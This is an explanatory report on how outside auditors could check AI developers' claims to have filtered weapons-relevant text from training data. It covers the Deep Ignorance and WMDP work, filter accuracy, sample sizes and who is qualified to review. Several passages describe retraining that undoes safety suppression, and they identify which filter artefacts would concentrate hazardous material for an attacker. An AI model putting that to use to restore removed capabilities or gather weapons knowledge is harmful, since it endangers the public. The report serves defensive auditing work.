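# Who may audit weapons-relevant AI training data: security clearances, expertise and the handling of hazardous information

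## What does an auditor of filtered training data have to examine?

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the next fragment of text across a huge number of documents, which make up its training corpus. Developers gather most of these documents in bulk from the web and add collections such as encyclopedias and scientific papers. They measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and even a modest research model may train on hundreds of billions of them. No one reads a corpus of that size before training begins, so it contains whatever was in its sources, including some text that could help a person make or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon ("weapons-relevant text").

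Some developers try to remove hazardous text before training a model. A filter is the procedure that decides which documents to drop. The dropped documents form the removed set, and the documents used for training form the retained set. Most leading developers now do at least basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). An auditor is a person or body outside the developer that uses non-public information to check the developer's claims. Here, the developer claims that it found and removed the hazardous text, so the model did not learn from it.

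The usual alternative to filtering is to train on everything and suppress the unwanted knowledge afterwards, for instance by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Suppression is fragile, especially in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. *Deep Ignorance*, a post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that a model is unlikely to help with something it never learned, even after all its refusals are removed. Filtering also has drawbacks, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists expense, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a developer must either leave some dangerous text in or remove some useful text.

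### What developers claim

Companies' published statements about filtering give an auditor little to test. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large companies disclose almost nothing about this work: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

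The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says the developer filtered the corpus for "harmful content". The only categories it names are personal data and sexually explicit material, and the developer leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. The report does not say that the filtering covered weapons-related content.

The auditor has to establish exactly what the developer claims to have filtered before testing that claim, which can fail in several ways. The developer may have defined the hazard too narrowly, or the filter may have missed documents that fit the definition. The filter may also have worked as designed on one copy of the corpus while the model trained on another copy, or on a later batch of text that nobody filtered.

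The evidence is also risky to share. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Two of his types matter for a corpus. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a detailed weapon design. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even when they are already public. Someone looking for a way to do harm faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task", and anyone who narrows the search helps them. Most documents in a web corpus are already public, so the corpus as a whole adds little risk. But a filter does this search when it picks out the hazardous documents and stores them together.

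### How one filter worked

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most detailed public account of such a filter. It came out in August 2025 and appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The team worked with proxy text, which was less dangerous biology on related subjects that specialists had collected to stand in for hazardous text. This let the team publish nearly everything about the filter, though they withheld the text it removed.

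The team began with a blocklist, a list of words and names that mark a document as suspect. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific terms that are rare in ordinary writing from 15,231 proxy papers. The model then confirmed that each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. Of each term's appearances in proxy papers and general biology papers, at least 40% had to be in proxy papers for the team to keep it, which left 6,178 terms.

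The filter checks every document against this list. A document with fewer than two of the terms is retained without further checks. A document with two or more is either removed immediately or passed to a classifier, a small model that scores how likely it is to be proxy text. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them positive examples. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a set threshold. Building and running the full pipeline took less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model.

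The order of the two stages matters for an audit because the classifier checks only the documents that the blocklist flags. It can clear a harmless document, but it cannot catch a hazardous one that the blocklist missed.

Training ran in two phases, a long pretraining phase on web text and a shorter "annealing" phase richer in scientific papers. The pretraining corpus held 409,935,485 documents. For the main experiments, the team filtered this corpus with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 34.5 million. For the annealing phase, the team tried a "strong" filter, which also used only the blocklist and removed 9.36% of documents, and a "weak" filter, which added the classifier and removed 4.96%.

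### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a filter finds its target. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter catches. Precision is the share of caught documents that really are targets. If TP is the number of target documents the filter flags, FN the number it misses and FP the number of harmless documents it flags, then

recall = TP / (TP + FN)  and  precision = TP / (TP + FP).

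Low recall means missed documents, hazardous text left in the retained set. Low precision means the developer is throwing away good text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of labelled documents. On the first, which consisted of scientific papers and machine-made rewrites of them (as lectures, exams and articles), recall was 98.02% and precision was 58.28%. The second set added web documents that a language model had labelled. Recall on this set was 98.21%, and precision fell to 44.02%.

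A recall of 98% sounds close to perfect, but the second figure says less about the web than it seems to. The web documents the team added all came from the pile that the blocklist had already flagged, so not one of them could count as a miss. The published counts bear this out. The first test set held 9,782 proxy documents, and 98.02% recall means that the blocklist missed about 194. Add 1,027 web documents with zero misses and recall comes to 98.21%, exactly the published number. What the team measured, then, is recall on scientific papers and on rewrites of them, from the same collection that supplied the blocklist. How much proxy text in forum posts, manuals or lecture notes slipped past, the two tests cannot show. (The finished models' low scores on proxy questions suggest that it was not a great deal.)

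Precision on the real corpus was probably far below 44%, because proxy text is much rarer there than in the test set, where it makes up a third of the documents. Another of the team's filters, which applied the same blocklist and then the classifier at a threshold of 0.5, removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If the classifier is roughly accurate, about one in nine of the documents that the blocklist flagged was proxy text.

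Suppose the same corpus held a little under four million proxy documents and the blocklist missed 2% of them. Fewer than 80,000 would remain among the 375 million retained documents, or about one in 5,000, so an auditor who read 10,000 at random would expect to find two. This estimate is a guess based on another guess, but its order of magnitude is enough to rule out random reading as the main method.

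### What the filtering achieved

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in filtering, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. After the team removed questions answerable by guesswork, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while the weakly and strongly filtered models scored 34% and 35%. In a harder format, where the model cannot compare the options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored 27% and 24%, which is about chance. Filtering had little effect on general ability. The average score over four standard tests was 56.1% without filtering, 57.9% with the weak filter and 55.5% with the strong one.

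O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. A leading suppression method, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the unwanted topic comes up, lost its effect after a small amount of the same retraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the method but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

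The paper acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little cost. According to the paper, the likely obstacle is a shortage of good text to retrain on, since the proxy papers and their test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Later work supports the advantage of filtering over suppressing knowledge after training and tries to extend it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and added training steps that push the model away from it. The one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

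Filtering gave no comparable protection when the information was in the prompt. The team had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from the summaries of proxy papers, then tested the trained models on them with and without the summary attached. The filtered model scored near chance without the summary, but close to the unfiltered model with it. A filtered model connected to a search engine can therefore recover much of the withheld information if it can find the text. An auditor who confirms that a developer removed the text learns something about what the model can do unaided, but much less about what it could do with the right document.

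### What an auditor might ask to see

The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline produces seven things that an auditor could request. They differ considerably in what they reveal and how dangerous they would be if misused.

| Item | What it reveals | Hazard compared with the raw corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Retained set | Missed documents; whether removal happened at all | Lower, though what remains is what the filter failed to recognise |
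| Removed set | What the filter catches in practice, and how much harmless text goes with it | Higher: nearly the same hazardous documents in a far smaller pile |
| Blocklist | Which subjects the developer thought of, and which it did not | Higher for its size: little technical detail, but a guide to where to look |
| Labelled examples | The working definition of "hazardous" | Highest: specialists have already done the selecting |
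| Classifier | How the filter scores documents, including ones the auditor supplies | Higher: it can rank any other collection of text in the same way |
| Thresholds | How strict the filter is | Negligible by themselves |
| Test questions | How the developer decided that the filter had worked | Varies; with answers attached, a digest of the knowledge itself |

The sorted material differs from the raw corpus in its concentration of proxy text. On the rough figures above, about one document in a hundred in the raw corpus contains proxy text, compared with one in nine in the removed set and nearly all of the positive labelled examples. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a model on 80,000 of the removed documents, the ones their classifier had scored highest. Token for token, these restored less proxy knowledge than the papers that specialists had selected, but they say the gap would probably close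 for an attacker who held everything the filter had removed. With a real filter, then, the labelled examples and the removed set would be close to the scarce material that an attacker lacks.

A filter's thresholds can completely change the meaning of a claim about it, and they are the easiest item on the list to hand over. The weak filter removed any document that scored above 0.0105, a very low threshold. When the team raised the threshold to 0.5 and ran both stages throughout training, the share of annealing documents removed fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. A developer could truthfully describe either version as "a blocklist followed by a classifier".

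An auditor also has to check the test questions, because a poor test can make a filter look better or worse than it is. On the full version of WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly when shown only the answer options, and researchers had to discard those questions before the scores were very informative.

An auditor must also examine records that tie the retained set to the model the developer released, which are less hazardous than most of the other material. Without that link, the developer could have trained the model on a different set from the one the auditor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the general version of this the "completeness problem", the difficulty of confirming that the developer has left out no relevant system or training run. A similar complication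 arises in *Deep Ignorance*. After the weak filter had removed documents from the annealing phase, the team replaced them with documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science steady. An auditor sampling that retained set would therefore find more borderline biology than the filter's description suggests, all of it included deliberately.

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a newer method that steers unwanted knowledge into one part of the model during training, after which the developer erases that part. A developer using this method still trains the model on hazardous text, so an auditor would have to examine the erasure as well as the corpus.

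### Whether anyone has done it

No one appears to have published an independent audit of a commercial developer's filtering, so the available evidence comes from developers' own reports. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier identified harmful weapons information and the team trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. The experiment tested something closer to the real target than proxy text, but the people who built the filter also reported the result.

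Outside scrutiny of AI companies is new. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they wrote in January 2026 that it "does not yet exist". Most outside evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers. Some have begun to get better access to models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes outside bodies testing one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its parameters, while Google could not see their questions. The evaluation did not examine the model's training data.

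The nearest precedent for auditing a corpus is a small demonstration that OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran with EleutherAI, using code from October 2024. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 private documents for those relevant to three fairly harmless microbes, without reading them. The search found 79% of the relevant documents for one microbe and about 60% for each of the other two. EleutherAI was a willing host, the UK's AI institute had supplied part of the text for the exercise, and there was no filter to check.

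## What must a reviewer know to recognise weapons-relevant text?

An auditor with both the removed and retained sets still has to decide which documents are hazardous, and a document's subject seldom shows which ones are. For example, gene therapies and some vaccines depend on viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists have altered to carry genes into cells. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) nonetheless counted viral vector research as an emerging area of risk, because they thought that wide public access to the details would bring little benefit and could do harm. A filter has to keep or drop a paper on viral vectors whole. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the main option for limiting dual-use data is to exclude large swaths of data from training.

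The danger of a text also depends on what its reader already has. A page of laboratory advice may tell a working virologist nothing new but help a beginner who would otherwise have given up. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, point out that besides a plan, an attacker needs equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. They argue that evaluators should ask what an AI model adds beyond a search engine, and concentrate on harms as large as a pandemic. A reviewer of training text similarly has to judge what the text would add for a particular reader. The answer also changes over time. Pannu and colleagues mention "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers operate remotely, as one reason why the practical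 barriers are falling.

### Labels that a model wrote

Before filtering any data, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to test how well various classifiers recognised text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for the test, so they generated some with a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for AI models. A "helpful-only" version of the same model produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the test of proxy knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues also used.

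The team compared six methods. The cheapest measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list of hazardous entities. Another compared how predictable a document was to an ordinary model and to one steeped in hazardous text. The two best methods relied on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. In one of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the constitution in its prompt and judged each document. This prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96, where

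F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a classifier with 96% precision and 96% recall would score 0.96. The other was a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned on labelled examples, and it scored 0.94.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole training corpus, so the small classifier did the scanning. The team then tried adding the prompted classifier, which had performed better on the test documents, as a second step. This combination failed on the real corpus. Models trained on the text it let through scored slightly higher on the hazardous subjects than models trained on everything. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that harm may be too nuanced to define in a prompt. Adding the list of names to the small classifier brought no consistent improvement either, so they used the small classifier alone.

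With that filter, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). The margin above chance (25%) shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction the team reported. The effect is real but modest, since two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. Scores on harmless subjects showed no significant drop.

Staff also read samples of the text the filter had flagged and judged that it matched what they wanted to remove. Chen and colleagues do not state how many samples staff read or what qualifications the readers had. Reading flagged text could not reveal documents the filter had missed, however expert the reader.

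If an auditor had arrived after the classifier test but before the training runs, and had reused the developer's labelled documents to save time, the auditor would have measured 0.96 for the prompted classifier and approved a step that turned out to be useless. Reusing a developer's labels repeats the developer's mistakes, including mistakes about what hazardous text looks like in practice. An independent check needs documents that resemble the actual corpus, labelled by people who did not build the filter.

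The experiment has a second circularity. It used WMDP questions both as the source of the harmful test documents and as the final test of the trained models. If WMDP left a subject out, neither check could have revealed that the filter ignored it.

### How the makers of WMDP chose their topics

It therefore matters that WMDP's makers deliberately left out the hazardous information itself. A consortium of academics and technical consultants built it in 2024, including people from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. They divided knowledge into general science, which a model should keep; hazardous information, which nobody should publish; and a band in between, from which they drew the questions. Each question concerns a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of something hazardous, so that researchers can test for the knowledge without the test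 becoming a manual.

Li and colleagues chose topics using threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack might proceed. In biology, the steps run from choosing an agent to designing, building, testing and releasing it. Specialists then wrote questions that an attacker might face at these steps. Coverage is deliberately uneven because Li and colleagues thought some areas of dual-use biology should not appear in a public list. They added nothing on the release of pandemic agents beyond what the historical questions covered.

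At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Experts also flagged any question they personally judged too sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Because most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, two more specialists examined each question in those fields. Outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. The first version had 4,157 questions, of which 2,225 were on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry.

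The team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after the team applied a suppression method to the models. This is decent evidence, though from only two models, that a model's score on proxy questions reflects its knowledge of more dangerous material. The team's private test did not test whether a filter built from proxy text would recognise more dangerous documents.

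The filter in *Deep Ignorance* depended on that kind of text. Its proxy papers were WMDP's biology "forget" corpus, 24,453 scientific papers that included the sources of the exam questions. The "retain" corpus held 66,360 papers on general biology, chosen partly by excluding papers that contained certain keywords. O'Brien and colleagues call these labels "gold", and they are better than labels from a language model. But an exam question drawn from a paper is weaker evidence of danger than an expert's finding that the paper is dangerous. Li and colleagues did not disclose which question came from which paper, so later users cannot easily check the labels. The two most fully described filtering experiments therefore both rest on choices that one consortium made in 2024.

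The consortium had no ready supply of cybersecurity papers, so it searched the code-sharing site GitHub by keyword. It had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 and kept those that scored 9 or more. Human reviewers could also use the test in the model's instructions, which accepted a passage only if it had enough technical detail for a reader to carry out an attack and excluded text that merely discussed attacks or listed resources about them.

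### From two grades to three or five

A label of "forget" or "retain" forces every borderline document to one side. Two proposals from 2026 use more grades.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort biology into three sets. "Catastrophe Avoidance" covers a very narrow range of topics, such as getting hold of dangerous live pathogens. "Biomedical DURC" includes general methods of engineering viruses; DURC stands for dual-use research of concern, the US government's term for research that others could readily misuse. "Related Biology" is everything that a model should discuss freely. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test requests (249, 149 and 144 for the three sets), and each request had to pass three rounds of review and win consensus. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing material in the first set from training data. They want verified scientists to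 have access to the second, so a model that serves those scientists has to learn it.

The standard for removal determines what counts as an error. Li and colleagues treated several kinds of virus engineering as knowledge to remove, while Marshall and colleagues would leave general methods available to qualified users. A methods paper left in the training data could therefore be a missed document by the first standard and correctly retained by the second. Auditors can count missed documents only after agreeing on a standard.

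Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts' judgements near the thresholds are subjective. They also tested 52 models, which refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of requests from the two riskier sets. Some of that spread reflects how much each developer cares about refusals, rather than where it thinks the line is. It is harder to explain in that way why most of the models answered every request on one theme in the highest-risk set, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety. If developers' filters also miss this theme, an auditor who takes common industry practice as the standard will miss it too.

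The other proposal concerns a different kind of data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science in February 2026, proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels". A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five levels. Level 0 holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers how viruses with the potential to cause animal pandemics spread between species and escape detection. Level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people, and level 4 covers variants with pandemic potential whose traits exceed those found in nature. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the proposal is meant to protect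 only a narrow band of data.

| Scheme | What it grades | Grades | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (2024) | Exam questions, with matching papers and code | Two | Suppress the "forget" material after training |
| BioTIER (2026) | Requests to a chatbot | Three | Remove the top set from training data; limit the middle set to verified users |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (2026) | Newly created pathogen data | Five | Control access more tightly at each level |

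None of the three was designed to grade web pages. The data levels apply to new laboratory data, such as genetic sequences and test results, mainly with specialised biological models in mind, and would not cover text already on the web. BioTIER grades requests, which are short and have one purpose, whereas a long document may contain one hazardous page among three hundred harmless ones.

The argument behind the data levels is still useful to an auditor. Bloomfield and colleagues complain that US policy requires scientists to judge whether a harmful result can be "reasonably anticipated", a test so vague that similar cases get different treatment. They want rules that specify the virus families, types of data and quantities. Their own draft levels still use the phrase, and they say that much work remains before the definitions are objective.

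They would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. A University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines how the levels would have worked in early 2020, when researchers everywhere needed data on a new virus quickly. A restricted dataset can become urgently needed within weeks, so its label needs to include a date as well as a level.

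### Biology, chemistry and cyber

A reviewer of biological text needs laboratory experience, because the hazardous part is often the practical detail that makes an experiment work. Someone who has only read about virology may be alarmed by a famous pathogen's name and skip a dull paragraph on troubleshooting. How much written help matters in practice remains uncertain. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in virology-related laboratory work, though the models showed signs of helping with particular subtasks. Some decisions in biology are easy. Li and colleagues think a developer could remove knowledge of historical weapons programmes with little loss to medicine or to defence against disease.

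In chemistry, texts on a single topic, such as how to make or obtain a substance, vary widely in hazard. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot order from the large suppliers or work in a regulated laboratory, and who must also purify, transport and disperse the product without attracting attention. A text is most useful to such an attacker where it offers a way around regulation, so a reviewer has to know what regulation normally prevents. Judging a text about dispersal also takes more than skill in synthesis. Li and colleagues were unsure enough about chemistry that they used their chemistry questions only to measure a model's knowledge, not to try to remove it.

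Reviewers of cybersecurity text often need to read code. About half of WMDP's cyber questions require the reader to interpret programs or network traffic. A reviewer can run code on an isolated machine to see what it does, whereas nobody can safely test a biological protocol that way.

Deciding what to remove is harder because most cyber knowledge serves attackers and defenders alike. Security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, using the same tools and write-ups as criminals. Exploit code, which takes advantage of a particular flaw in a program, also goes out of date quickly, because it is of little use once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have updated. A document may therefore be dangerous when a developer collects it and nearly harmless when an auditor reads it. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it can take skilled people years, but once someone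 has built the exploit into a ready-made tool, much less capable attackers can use it. A reviewer has to establish which software is still vulnerable and how much work an attacker would still have to do after reading the text.

Li and colleagues also measured how much other knowledge a model loses when the boundary around hazardous knowledge is crude. When they applied their suppression method to Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, its score on an introductory computer-security exam fell from 84% to 46%. Its virology score fell from 57% to 28%, while its average over all subjects fell only from 73% to 69%. Filtering works differently, but a filter with overly broad labels could cause the same damage, which would harm people who do defensive work.

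### How often experts agree

Labels produced by consensus rules like BioTIER's do not show how often the experts disagreed. The best available measurement of such disagreement comes from a related task. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess four real projects from a student genetic engineering competition. Each project received 8 to 11 expert reviews. The reviewers read a short packet, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, and rated the risk of misuse from 1 to 5.

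The experts' ratings varied as much as the students' did, and on two of the projects they spanned four of the five points. The experts' estimates of the share of current research in the field that could be of dual-use concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

Greene and colleagues also offered eight possible precautions, such as extra training or stopping the project. Two experts who had reviewed the same project agreed, on average, about 60% of the time on whether to recommend a given precaution. That is worse than it sounds. The experts recommended 2.43 of the eight precautions on average, or about 30%. Two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree with probability

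0.30² + 0.70² = 0.58,

so the experts did barely better than chance.

A panel does not necessarily solve this problem. Two of eight experts wanted to stop one of the projects. If a quarter of all experts share that view, a randomly chosen audit team of five has a (1 − 2/8)⁵, or about 24%, chance of including none of them, and could therefore miss the objection.

The study probably overstates how much reviewers would disagree in an audit. Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, and the reviewers worked alone and could not ask the project teams for more information. A random sample of a corpus would contain mostly obvious cases. But a filter's errors tend to be on borderline documents, so an auditor looking for errors will mostly read those.

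Some of the disagreement came from definitions. Students rated a project that involved making an illegal drug much riskier than experts did (3.5 against 1.8). Greene and colleagues suspect that the two groups differed over whether drug production counts as "dual use", which a sentence in the instructions could have settled. They also recommend that reviewers write down exactly what could be harmed and how, and form a view in private before any discussion. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a 2021 web tool for scientists assessing their own research, takes a similar approach. It presents the most important questions from existing guidance in yes-or-no form, each with an explanation and examples from the literature.

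### An invented disagreement

A corpus might contain a training handout from a laboratory that makes vaccines for farm animals. The handout lists what tends to go wrong when growing a certain animal virus and how the staff fix each problem. The virus does not infect people.

Ana, a virologist, marks the handout harmless because any trained colleague knows these fixes, the virus is no threat to humans, and vaccine makers need their new staff to learn them. Ben, who has worked both in a laboratory and in threat assessment, marks it hazardous because published papers usually skip such fixes, a beginner working alone would be stuck without them, and he believes they would work equally well on a related virus that does infect people.

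Both have read the handout correctly. Ana has a trained reader in mind and Ben a beginner. Ana is grading the virus that the handout names, and Ben is grading the method. Ana also lets the benefit to vaccine makers count in the handout's favour. Written criteria could take these choices out of their hands:

- Judge the text for a reader who has a biology degree and no experienced colleague to ask.
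- Count a method as hazardous if it would work, without changes, on any agent on an agreed list.
- Treat the information as already available only if a standard textbook gives the same detail.
- Record the benefits separately, and do not let them lower the hazard grade.

Under these rules, Ana's arguments about trained colleagues and vaccine makers both fail. Different rules might favour her. If the developer had promised to remove only BioTIER's top set, the handout might well belong in the middle set and stay in the corpus. Someone has to choose the rules before the review starts, and if a government chose them, they may be classified.

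Ana and Ben then disagree only about whether the fixes would work on the related virus. No wording can settle that, so they need a third person who has grown both viruses.

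## Are there enough qualified and independent reviewers?

Settling a dispute like Ana and Ben's requires one more virologist. An audit needs such experts for as long as it takes to read the data, which depends on how strong a claim the auditor wants to support.

### How much reading an audit takes

Suppose an auditor draws documents at random from the retained set, reads them all and finds nothing hazardous. If the true share of hazardous documents is p, the chance that n random documents are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

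n ≈ 3 / p,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 retained documents is hazardous, the auditor has to read about 30,000 documents and find none. At one minute each that is 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a commercial corpus ten times the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance* would need the same size of sample. In a larger corpus, though, a clean result leaves room for more hazardous documents. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* left about 375 million documents in the pretraining corpus, and a clean result could not rule out that one in 10,000 of them is hazardous. That would be 37,500 documents, more than WMDP's entire collection of proxy biology papers (24,453).

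| Claim about the retained set | Documents to read, finding none | Hours at one minute each | Hazardous documents that could remain among 375 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 375,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 37,500 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | 375 |

Random reading is much better at catching gross failures. On the earlier rough estimate, about one document in a hundred in the unfiltered corpus was proxy text. An auditor who read 300 documents from a corpus like that would have a 95% chance of meeting at least one, so five hours would usually be enough to expose a developer that had never run its filter. (Real weapons-relevant text is presumably rarer than proxy text, so in practice it would take longer.)

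A good filter can also fail the test. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the claimed rate, a sample of 30,000 documents would still contain at least one hazardous document about a quarter of the time. An auditor who decides in advance to allow one hazardous document has to read about 47,000 documents to support the same claim.

All of these figures assume that the reviewer never errs. If a reviewer who recognises only half of the hazardous documents reads 30,000 documents and finds none, the result shows only that at most 1 in 5,000 is hazardous, so the data could still contain up to 75,000 hazardous documents. The assumption is false, since the experts in Greene and colleagues' study agreed on precautions barely more often than chance, though on borderline cases. It is unknown how often reviewers err on ordinary web documents.

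An auditor could measure a reviewer's error rate by adding documents with known grades to the sample. If the reviewer caught 45 of 50 planted proxy papers, the auditor would estimate a miss rate of about 10% and raise the sample to some 33,000 documents. The true miss rate could be higher, because proxy text may be easier to spot than the real target. False alarms also take time, since a reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand will send about 30 of them to a second expert.

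One minute per document is also a guess. A corpus of 400 million documents and 400 billion tokens averages about 750 words a document, which takes around three minutes to read properly. Most web pages are obviously harmless, though. If a generalist could set aside 98 of every 100 at a glance, specialists would have 600 left to review, which would take 150 hours at 15 minutes each. But the generalist might also set aside dull troubleshooting notes that only someone with laboratory experience would recognise as dangerous.

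Suppose six developers each produced one new corpus a year, and a biologist, a chemist and a security specialist each read the whole sample of 30,000. That would take 9,000 hours a year, or roughly five people working full time. The stricter standard of 1 in a million would take nearly 500 people, so the audit would have to rely on something other than human reading, perhaps on AI models as reviewers. At the weaker standard, the hours are less of a problem than finding even a handful of people who are qualified, independent of the developers and allowed to see the text.

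### Who could do the reading

There appears to be no published count of qualified, independent reviewers. Two government bodies test AI models before release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, but neither seems to publish how many of its staff specialise in chemical or biological weapons. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research don't seem to publish this either. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. They also want the reports to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which is at least as important as a headcount for this kind of work.

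Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) give the most pessimistic view of the supply of reviewers in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, a workshop paper on outside scrutiny of AI developers. They wrote that assessing biosecurity risks probably takes experience in countering the spread of biological weapons and knowledge of the harm different pathogens can do. This expertise "may be possessed by only a few government actors", which makes it hard to hire.

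That is one hedged sentence from three years ago, and it is about assessing AI models rather than reading documents. Later projects have found specialists outside government without obvious trouble. Marshall and colleagues had 15 specialists with doctorates write the BioTIER requests, and Greene and colleagues had 18 experienced reviewers. But both groups were small, and neither had to commit to months of reading.

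How many people are qualified depends on what reviewers have to judge. Many university virologists could say whether a paper describes a general method for engineering viruses. Far fewer people could say whether a particular detail would have removed an obstacle for someone building a weapon, because they would need to know where such attempts tend to fail. The 2023 claim looks too pessimistic if reviewers only have to check whether the developer removed the proxy-like material it promised to remove, but it may still hold if they have to judge whether that was the right material to remove.

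Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight, partly because most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who understand fast-changing AI systems. But governments may know more than private auditors about weapons, and Anderljung and colleagues accordingly recommended that governments lend their own experts to assessments that bear on national security. A check of weapons-relevant training data needs both kinds of knowledge, so it fits awkwardly into a mostly private system.

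Brundage and colleagues propose a mixed team in which a lead auditor takes responsibility for the scope, conclusions and report, and hires subcontractors for subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. The subcontractors can come from specialist firms, universities or government. The paper acknowledges the danger that the lead becomes a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Making the lead auditor sign the findings, which has improved results in financial auditing, is a partial remedy. But a signature gives less assurance when the lead cannot judge the evidence, as when an accountant signs for a virologist's reading of 600 documents and takes nearly all of it on trust.

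Brundage and colleagues also want to train graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors as auditors, since many people in academia have much of the necessary technical skill and could benefit from the extra income. This is sensible for most audit work, but recruits who handle hazardous text may each need some form of vetting, which can be slow.

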